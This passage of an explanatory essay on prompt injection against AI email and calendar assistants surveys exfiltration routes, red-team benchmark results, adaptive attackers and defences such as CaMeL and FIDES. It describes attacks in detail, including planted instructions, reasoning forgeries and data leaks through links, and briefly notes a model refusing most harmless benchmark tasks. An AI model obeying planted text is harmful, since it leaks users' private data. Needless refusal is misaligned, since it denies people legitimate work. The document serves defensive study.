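She loses the least by removing the assistant's ability to send. The assistant still searches and writes, and she sends the message herself. Willison also generally considers this the easiest of the three to remove.

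OpenAI offers a version of this as a setting called *Lockdown Mode*. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web, and disables agent mode and deep research. On personal accounts it also blocks connected-app actions that conflict with its protections. OpenAI says the restrictions are deterministic, meaning ordinary software applies them whatever the model produces. The company recommends the mode for people with sensitive data and considers it unnecessary for most users. Willison likes the design, but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

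### Ways out that don't look like sending

Removing an assistant's ability to send messages is not enough to keep data from leaking, as the images and links in the Copilot attacks showed. Researchers have since found other ways to get data out of mail and calendar products. The email app Superhuman allowed its assistant's answers to load images from Google's document site. The same site hosts Google Forms, which can record data sent in a web address, so one planted email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others to an attacker's form. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let an agent send email without approval only to the user, but the message could contain an image from an outside server, and opening the message sent data to that server.

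A calendar can work in the same way. In January 2026, TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* described an attack found by the security company Miggo. Gemini summarized the user's private meetings in the description of a new event. In many company calendars, the attacker could see that event, so Gemini could leak the summary just by changing a calendar.

A model can leak data through its choice of which pages to open. Anthropic had restricted Claude's web-reading tool to addresses that the user typed or that a search returned, to stop the model from making up addresses containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them one at a time. Although the site supplied every address, Paul could read the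 user's name, city and employer from the sequence of visits. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

Any effect of the assistant's actions that an outsider can observe is therefore a way to send data out. OpenAI similarly advises administrators to enable an app's write actions only if they are confident that no malicious person can see the result. Proposing a meeting to the supplier fails this test because the supplier has to see the proposal.

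This result is a problem for the view that 95% is a failing grade, since a list of blocked exits can be incomplete just as a filter for attacks can. But developers can deny all outside connections and then allow a few that they have examined, while nobody can list every possible sentence. A closed exit also stays closed however the attacker words the email. The strict version works if developers start from no connections and check again whenever they add a feature, which the makers of these products failed to do.

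### A false summary needs no way out

Removing an assistant's ability to send data does not prevent outside content from falsifying its answers. A stranger's email could make a read-only assistant give Ana the wrong bank account for the deposit, and she would then make the payment herself.

Meta acknowledges that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answer, which it considers a less serious result of prompt injection. That ranking seems doubtful for someone who relies on an agent's answers to pay invoices. OpenAI also warns that an injection can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong in Lockdown Mode.

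*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) used medical reports to compare an agent with broad access with a redesigned system whose parts had only the access they needed, in 500 attack trials across five language models. The redesign made one kind of network attack impossible. It also cut the success rate of attacks through text planted in retrieved documents from 31% to 10%, and of attacks through data fields from 42% to 25%. Restricting access isn't enough to make the output trustworthy, because the model still has to read the data to write the report.

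A model can give a false answer without obeying a hidden command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes mistaking data for an instruction from *judgment manipulation*, in which data distorts the agent's decision without being treated as an instruction. An email that falsely claims to contain a corrected quote could do this. Excluding outside content would prevent it, but then the assistant couldn't read the real quote either. In practice, Ana can protect herself by opening the original message before she acts on a price or an account number.

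### Asking Ana first

Under the Rule of Two, an assistant with all three properties can still work if a person approves what it does. Approval is most useful when the screen shows the exact recipient and the full text, and the software waits for an answer. Ana would probably notice a rival's quote addressed to a stranger, but probably not a wrong price in an otherwise sensible message, since she had asked the assistant to find the price for her.

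The user's approval also has to come before the agent's action takes effect. PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, published in January 2026, describes a second attack on Notion, which began with hidden text in a job applicant's CV. Notion asked the user whether to trust an outside site only after saving the agent's edit, which contained an image. By requesting the image, the user's browser had already sent the contents of a hiring document, including salary expectations, to the attacker, so clicking "no" made no difference. Notion's bug-reporting service first closed the report as not applicable, and the company fixed the flaw once its own team learned of it.

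There is also good evidence that people approve requests out of habit, although it comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence of habit. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

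The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on the perceived risk, their trust in it, and their time and energy.

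More hopefully, Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the whole plans its coding agent presented, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Approving one message to a supplier is more like approving a plan than approving one more command in a long series. Ana's approval probably gives some protection if her assistant asks only once, about a complete email, but if it asks about every search, label and calendar change, she will probably approve them all without reading them, even the important one.

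In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make the automatic check the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A developer might treat this check as Meta's "reliable means of validation", and Meta is researching agents that supervise other agents. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have called its August announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison agrees that an automatic check is better than constant requests for approval, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent tests. If a classifier can replace the person, the Rule of Two permits all three properties together, and the rule's protection then depends on how well the classifier resists attack.

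### Splitting the work

Supporters of the rule have a better answer than constant approval. They can divide a task so that no part has all three properties. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software developers, gives an example in which one session examines private code and writes a research plan. A second session, with web access but no private code, carries out the research and writes up the results. A third uses the results to fix the code. The developer reads each document before passing it on.

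For Ana, the first session could read her mail, but not send or change anything, and write a short note with the supplier's name, the price and the date of the quote. She would check the note against the original email. A new session would then receive the note and her free hours, but not the stranger's email, and write to the supplier. This works only if the stranger's instructions don't get into the note, and Måløy's attack on Word shows that a model can copy such instructions from one document to the next. A note with three short fields leaves little room for them and is easier to check than a two-page summary.

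Meta also allows an agent to change properties within one session if the change can't be reversed. The assistant could first research the supplier on the web with no access to Ana's accounts, then permanently lose its outward connections before it opens her mail. Any instruction it picked up on the web would still be in its context, but the assistant would have no way to send her data out.

The simplest way to avoid this combination is to remove the send function. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector for Proton Mail with a setting in which the assistant can file, label and draft messages but never receives the five tools that send them. The developer reasons that a persuasive email can get a model to abandon a refusal, but can't make it use a tool it doesn't have. In the setting that allows sending, the connector requires the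 assistant to declare that the user has confirmed the message. Considus calls this a speed bump because a manipulated assistant could declare this without the user's confirmation.

Another rule in the same connector blocks sending to any address that has appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment. If an email says to forward all invoices to a new address, the rule blocks the forwarding. But it accepts addresses from the "From" line, so a stranger who writes to Ana becomes a permitted recipient. If the stranger's email says to reply with the invoices, that reply would pass this check.

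*Agentic AI and Security* goes further and advises readers not to let a language model read their email at all, though it offers the split as a fallback. For Ana, following that advice would mean not building the product. An assistant that finds the quote and leaves a draft is usable, and takes her a few extra seconds per message. The rule is much more restrictive for an assistant that answers customers overnight, which has to read strangers' mail, use company records and send replies while nobody is watching. Meta concedes that such background tasks are hard to fit into its rule. Anyone who wants an assistant like this has to rely on the model to resist manipulation, or on software that controls where each piece of data may go.

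## The case for making the model and its filters resist

The developer of an overnight assistant like this cannot follow Willison's rule. The usual alternative is to train the model to ignore planted instructions and add filters to catch the attacks it misses. If that works well enough, Ana can have an assistant that both reads the supplier's quote and sends the reply.

The large AI companies have mostly taken this approach, and attacks now succeed far less often in their tests. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the model's results with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. But in September, Anthropic published a test in which an improved attacker broke Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

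### Training, scanning and blocking

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it illustrated the problem with an example much like Ana's. A user asks an assistant to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but contains white text, invisible to the user, telling the assistant to forward every message with the word "confidential" to an outside address. Three layers of defence could stop this attack.

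The innermost layer is the model's training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, planting injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model for recognising and refusing them, even when they sound official or urgent. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers proposed a related method, the *instruction hierarchy*, which trains the model to give system instructions the most authority, followed by the user's messages and then tool results.

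The next layer is a classifier that scans incoming text. Anthropic's current version, which it calls prompt injection probes, inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. Google added similar classifiers to Gemini after the calendar attacks, and Microsoft already had one in Copilot when EchoLeak got past it.

The outermost layer checks what the model is about to do. In Anthropic's *auto mode*, a second classifier examines tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous, while the probes continue to scan incoming text. OpenAI and Google also ask the user to confirm some actions at this point. In the vendor example, a politely worded instruction might get past the scanner, but the action check could still catch confidential mail being sent to an unknown address. It would be less likely to catch a single document sent to a supplier,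 because Ana sends documents to suppliers every day.

Anthropic's original safeguards for its browser agent barely reduced the success rate of attacks in one test, but improved ones reduced it substantially. The company used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Anthropic wrote that even a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

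### Anthropic's browser tests

With each major model, AI developers publish a *system card* that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a browser test with 129 environments, each containing an attack by professional red-teamers, who attack a system for its developer to find weaknesses. Anthropic kept these environments out of training and chose them so that the model always encountered the attack. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the injection had worked. For the card of Claude Fable 5.1, which appeared in September, Anthropic used a set of 110 environments.

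| Model | Test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Fable 5 | September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
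| Opus 5 | September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |

All these runs used extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, a product it always ships with the probes. It turned the safeguards off only to measure the model by itself.

Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8, but the filters made an even bigger difference. With auto mode on, attackers succeeded in only one of the 129 environments against Opus 4.8, which had failed in most of them without safeguards. This is the best evidence for layered defences, because it means a developer can protect users even when the model is fairly easy to trick.

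The zeros may understate the risk, though. Anthropic's red-teamers developed the September attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, then ran them on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 without rewriting them for those models. And even when attackers break none of 110 environments, nearly 3% of similar environments could still be breakable, at 95% confidence.

Newer and more capable models are not always harder to attack. Sonnet 5 did better without safeguards than any of the more powerful models in the table, and Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, criticise Anthropic in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* for quietly reporting weaker resistance to prompt injection beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude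 Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

A test by an outside company, Gray Swan, allows some comparison between developers. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to plant instructions that make AI agents do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment. It worked with several developers and the British and American government bodies that test AI models to turn the successful entries into a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The version in the Opus 5 card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they worked on several models.

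A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. Both models ran without additional safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on OpenAI's public service, had rates of 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt against it was more likely to succeed than 15 against Opus 5.

By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks from newer competitions. On the larger set, the same Opus 5 model had a 15-attempt rate of 4.8%, more than double the July figure. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates on the list, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The strongest model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

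In its account of the new version, Anthropic acknowledges that models used as targets in a competition usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people fitted their attacks to those models. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but the published rates are for attacks written against other models, whereas someone attacking users of Fable 5.1 would write attacks for that model.

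The September tests also differed because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model such as Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. This *fallback* happened in 23% of runs on the Gray Swan benchmark and made almost no difference to the success rate there, but it made a large difference in the coding tests.

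### Gemini 4, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2

*FrontierBreach* covers more recent models and produces a different ranking. PromptArmor, the security company that found the second Notion attack, built it by taking tasks from a benchmark of professional work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and inserting attacks modelled on ones its researchers had seen in real products. The table gives each figure with its margin of error at 95% confidence.

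| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 |

PromptArmor made these measurements, not the models' developers. They include GPT-6 Astra but not its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), did no better than Opus 5 on this test. The margins of error for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap, so their order could be chance, but the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is probably real.

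PromptArmor sells assessments of AI risk and advertises that its attacks succeed more often than anyone else's, so it had reason to choose hard cases. Anthropic had the opposite incentive when it chose what to put in a system card. A buyer would learn very little about Opus 5 by comparing only its 0.2% from one source with its 10.0% from the other, because the attacks, the tasks and the number of attempts all differ. But both sources show a very large gap between the best and worst models, so choosing a more resistant model for Ana's assistant can reduce her exposure many times over, even before adding a filter.

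### Fifteen attempts are not fifteen coin tosses

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, does not quite match Gray Swan's results. With *p* = 0.2% and *n* = 15, as for Opus 5 in July, it gives

$$1-(1-0.002)^{15} \approx 0.030$$

or 3.0%. Gray Swan measured 2.0%. The formula also comes out too high for the other models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Formula, 15 attempts | Measured, 15 attempts |
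|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Rounding accounts for part of the gap where the rates are tiny, but it can't explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that no attack ever works in 98 of 100 scenarios, and that each attempt has a 10% chance in the other two. A single attempt then succeeds 0.2% of the time on average. After 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in about 1.6% of them, and more attempts can't raise that above 2% because no attack works in the other 98.

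An older model shows the same effect on a larger scale. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have had a 95% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and near certainty long before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attacks still failed in about a fifth of cases. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

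So for attacks from a fixed collection, the formula tends to overestimate the attacker's chance of success, though an attacker who learns from each failure can still do better than it predicts. Attempts on different people are also linked. If an attacker sends one email to a thousand inboxes, the same model reads it in many of them, so an email that works once will probably work again.

### When the attacker can revise

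The main objection to all these numbers is that a fixed test overstates how well a defence works. A developer can train against the known attacks, deliberately or not, while a real attacker looks for one that the developer has not seen. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, made this case in October 2025. According to a summary by Ye and colleagues, it found that human red-teamers routinely reached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks. The models in that paper are now old, but Anthropic cites the paper in both system cards and warns that tests on known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

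Anthropic therefore also uses *adaptive* attackers, which revise their attacks based on the results. One is Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves through search and reinforcement learning, with help from human experts. Gray Swan trained it against earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then ran it against newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts in each. In July, 0.56% of its attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on and safeguards off.

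For the September card, Gray Swan also built a stronger version, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with thinking on, followed in brackets by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model | Earlier Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
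| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 looked almost negligible in the first column but rose to nine in ten in the second because the attacker had become better, not because the model had become worse. Even with the probes on, the attacker eventually got through in every scenario. The probes stopped about 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Opus 5, but only about 19% of those on Sonnet 5.

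The fallback distorts some of these figures. Shade's attacks often set off the hacking classifier, which then handed the task to the less resistant Opus 4.8. That is largely why Opus 5's rate against the earlier Shade rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. In Fable 5.1's stronger test, all the successful attacks were on answers from the fallback model, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This is encouraging, but the classifier had not flagged those requests, so they may have contained the milder attacks. Customers also get the whole system, including the fallback. The safeguard against hacking made these attacks easier, and Anthropic says it is working on the interaction.

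Anthropic considers the stronger test "highly permissive". Shade practises on the same scenarios that make up the test, and it gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the assistant, and repeated attempts make discovery more likely. Both are good reasons not to read 90.93% as Ana's risk. But an attacker can buy a subscription to the same assistant, connect their own mailbox and practise there without sending Ana anything. They still wouldn't know her settings or what is in her mail, but the model and the filters would be the same.

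Academic researchers are building self-improving attackers too. *ECLIPSE* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tests its plans in a simulated environment, keeps the ones that work and steers the agent back when it strays. Its success rate was as high as 96.7% without a defence and 69.2% against a common safety filter. In these experiments, the attacker is the agent's own user and can also alter the tools. A stranger emailing Ana would have neither kind of access, so the results are better evidence of how fast automated attacks are improving than of the risk from email.

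Auto mode is the clearest case of a good score failing to predict an attack. According to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code, its programming agent, in auto mode. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He set up a website where the agent, asked only for a summary, met a series of ordinary obstacles and ended up running his code while working around them. He planted no harmful instruction for a scanner to find.

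Rehberger's attack requires an agent that can run programs, which many mail assistants can't do. His sample was also too small to establish a success rate. But 720 failed attempts did not reveal the attack, because they all tested for something else.

### Why models mistake who is speaking

Ye and colleagues, who ran the role-confusion experiments, offer an explanation for the low scores on familiar attacks and high scores on new ones. They suspect that models memorise what known attacks look like and do not track where text comes from.

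To find out how a model identifies who is speaking, researchers wrote text that imitated the model's own reasoning and put it in user messages or tool output, where that reasoning would never appear. A model normally acts on its own reasoning without checking it. The forgeries worked about as often with an absurd justification (60%) as with a plausible one (63%), so the models were evidently not evaluating the argument. When another model reworded the forgeries to keep their content but remove the style of model reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

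Measurements inside one of the models agree with this. Ye and colleagues took an ordinary conversation about gardening and used their classifier to estimate how strongly the model registered each passage as its own reasoning. The reasoning passages scored 85% with the correct labels, 83% without any labels, and 85% when every passage was labeled as the user's. The labels hardly affected the score as long as the passages were written in the style of reasoning.

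This weakens any defence that depends on labels, because an attacker can choose the style of the text even though the provider controls the labels. It also suggests that a developer could have incoming email reworded in a neutral style before the assistant reads it. That might stop forgeries of this type, but 10% of the reworded ones still worked. Rewording could also change the supplier's prices and terms, which Ana needs exactly as written.

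The experiments covered OpenAI's GPT-5 family, o4-mini and two of its open models, all older than the Claude models in the 2026 system cards. Anthropic's training may have taught its newer models to keep track of sources, or it may have taught them a much longer list of attacks. Either would lower the score on Gray Swan's benchmark. The results for the stronger Shade fit the second explanation better, though they don't prove it. Role confusion also doesn't explain Rehberger's attack, in which the agent was never mistaken about who asked for what.

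### From browsers and code to a mailbox

Anthropic's three tests by surface cover coding, computer use and browser use, but none has the model working through a mail connector. The closest match to Ana's assistant is the tool-use part of Gray Swan's benchmark, in which a model calls functions and reads the results. Fable 5.1's attack success rate there was 0.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and 4.1% for operating a computer through its screen. An assistant that reads mail through a connector may therefore be safer than one that clicks through a webmail page. But this part of the benchmark uses a fixed collection of attacks, and the coding results show that such a score may be a poor guide to how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts.

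The tests are in some ways harder for the model than real life. In the browser test the model always encounters the attack, whereas a planted email reaches it only by turning up in a search or being among the latest messages. The tester also knows after every attempt whether it worked, while a stranger who emails Ana usually hears nothing when the attack fails.

Email is also harder to defend for other reasons. A web page that gives orders to an AI is suspicious, but an email asking its recipient to send a document is normal. When Ana tells her assistant to deal with her morning mail, she wants it to act on some of those requests. A filter strict enough to stop every request from a stranger would also stop a new customer's order. Gray Swan's scenarios also count only harmful actions as successful attacks, so an email that merely persuades the assistant to report the wrong price would not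 raise the score.

The most direct evidence on mail is the public challenge that Willison described, in which about 6,000 emails failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Opus 4.6. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In a coding environment, according to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts. An attack success rate therefore measures how a model performs on a particular task against particular attackers, and a buyer who applies it to a different product is mostly guessing.

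### What would settle the dispute

OpenAI's statement and Anthropic's zeros do not strictly contradict each other, because OpenAI was talking about whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection, while Anthropic measured how often particular attacks worked. No number of failed attacks can prove that the next one will fail, and one success doesn't show that a product is too dangerous to use. The Decoder reports that the zero holds only for browser agents in Anthropic's software with auto mode on.

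The practical disagreement is over what happens as attackers put in more effort. A good test would use a mail and calendar assistant as customers get it, with every layer of defence on. The attackers would know how the defences work, have their own copies to practise on, use AI agents as the Cato team did, and earn money for each success. The testers would publish the attackers' success rate against the time and money spent. If the rate stayed close to zero as the effort grew tenfold and then a hundredfold, across several generations of models, developers could reasonably treat the problem as solved for most purposes. If every better attacker brought the rate back up, as the stronger Shade did in coding, a low rate would mainly mean that attackers had not yet tried hard enough.

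The closest thing to this is a live bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for attacking the latest model directly. Anthropic reported results from one in earlier system cards, but in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5.

Researchers could also repeat the experiments of Ye and colleagues on current models. If the models internally represented a command in an email as tool output, even when it sounded like Ana, and those with the clearest separation also best resisted unfamiliar attacks, that would be strong evidence that training had fixed the cause. If they still represented the command as Ana's, the low scores would depend on recognising known attacks, and developers should expect the scores to rise again with each new kind of attack.

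## The case for controlling data flows outside the model

Some researchers want an assistant that stays safe even if its model obeys every planted instruction it reads. They would still let Ana's assistant read her private data and outside content and send messages, but ordinary software would decide which tools run and where each piece of data may go. This method, called *information-flow control*, labels data by origin and sensitivity and checks the labels before the data moves. It could serve as the "reliable means of validation" in Meta's Rule of Two, without relying on a classifier that an attacker might fool.

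### A planner that never reads the mail

The simplest version, which Willison proposed in 2023 as the "dual LLM" pattern, uses two models. A *privileged* model receives Ana's request and can call tools, but never reads text from outside. A *quarantined* model reads the outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them. When the quarantined model finds a price in an email, the software stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name, and can put VAR1 into a message without reading the price.

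Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) include this approach among the six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The designs share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current language models, so each design gives up some flexibility.

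| Pattern | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
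| Dual LLM | The planning model handles outside text only by name | Corrupt the values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, which ordinary software runs | Corrupt the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an email and calendar assistant plan first, use two models, or write its plan as code, and CaMeL does all three.

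### CaMeL

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and the design borrows from the remedy that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
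3. The interpreter labels every value with its *Sources*, meaning where it came from, and its *Readers*, meaning who may see it.
4. When the program needs something from a piece of text, it calls the quarantined model, which returns a value in a specified form. The interpreter labels that value too.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a short function that takes the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

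A value made from two others has to carry the restrictions of both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for this that looks as follows in CaMeL's terms:

$$\mathrm{Sources}(xy)=\mathrm{Sources}(x)\cup\mathrm{Sources}(y)\qquad \mathrm{Readers}(xy)=\mathrm{Readers}(x)\cap\mathrm{Readers}(y)$$

If Ana's assistant combines a supplier's email with an internal price list, the result has two sources, and only people who are allowed to read both can receive it.

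CaMeL also addresses David C's doubt about using Hardy's remedy with a language model, because the interpreter, not the model, tracks whose request each call serves.

### Where the hidden instruction stops

Suppose Ana's supplier is called Norwick. For her request to find the latest quote and propose a meeting, the privileged model might write a program like this:

```
1  address = find_contact("Norwick")
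2  threads = search_threads("Norwick quote")
3  quote   = ask_quarantined("latest price and its date", threads)
4  slot    = suggest_time("next week")
5  send_message(address, "Could we meet on " + slot + "?")
6  show_to_user(quote)
```

One of the emails from line 2 contains a hidden instruction to forward Ana's contracts to an outside address. In an ordinary assistant, the model that reads this email also chooses the next tool call. Here the quarantined model reads it at line 3. Even if that model follows the instruction, it has no tool for forwarding anything and can return only a price and a date. No line of the program forwards a contract, and the email cannot add one, because the privileged model finished the program before the search ran and never receives the email.

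An attacker could instead try to corrupt a value that the program uses. Suppose line 1 had taken Norwick's address from the email instead of Ana's contacts. The hidden text could then supply the attacker's address, and the program, running as written, would try to send a message there. The attack would get as far as line 5, where the interpreter checks the policy before running `send_message`, finds that the recipient's address came from an outside email, and blocks the call.

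The same check also causes trouble for Ana when there is no attack. The free slot in line 4 comes from her calendar, which Norwick has no right to read, so a strict policy would block it. Either someone has to write an exception to let free times go to anyone Ana has named, or the software has to ask her.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee *control-flow integrity*. The user's request and other trusted information determine the program, and outside text can affect which of its branches runs but can't add a new one. The policies limit what data may go into each call.

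Neither protection ensures that the contents are accurate. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. Malicious text in the calendar can alter the schedule that the assistant sends, but not the recipient. Hidden text in Norwick's email could likewise make the quarantined model return the wrong price at line 3, which line 6 would then show to Ana.

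The guarantee also assumes that Ana wrote the request, so it doesn't protect against requests she didn't write, such as the ones that the Reprompt and SearchLeak links put into Copilot. It assumes that the tools are trustworthy too, since a malicious tool could return anything under a trusted label.

### FIDES labels the context

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate everything. Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time, as an ordinary assistant does, and labels the planner's whole context. The context starts out trusted. If an outsider's email enters it, the label drops to untrusted, and from then on the software refuses any consequential tool call.

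With that rule alone, an assistant would become nearly useless after opening its first email. FIDES therefore shows the planner a variable name in place of any part of a tool's result that would lower the label. The planner might see the arrival time of each of Norwick's emails, which the mail service recorded, but only a variable name for the body. It can then choose the latest email without reading any of them. An isolated model without tools can extract the price from the body into another variable.

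Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. A consequential tool call must come from a trusted context, and data may be sent only if everyone who can receive it is allowed to read it. A developer can apply these policies separately to different arguments of a call, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message body.

### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from one benchmark. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, in which an agent uses simulated accounts for office work, banking, travel and the chat service Slack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attacks are placed where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. A program then inspects the accounts to see whether the agent finished the user's task and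 whether it carried out the attacker's. The two resulting scores are *utility*, which measures completed user tasks, and the attack success rate. *AgentDojo* describes its own attacks as relatively simple.

Those attacks are now too easy to resist to be a useful test of new models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, and none of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5, even without flow control. Attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded 1.5% of the time, but it also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. For current models, AgentDojo is better at measuring the drawbacks of flow control than the protection it provides. The security case for flow control rests on its design, which should stop a hidden command however the attacker words it. That matters if attackers improve as quickly as the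 stronger Shade did.

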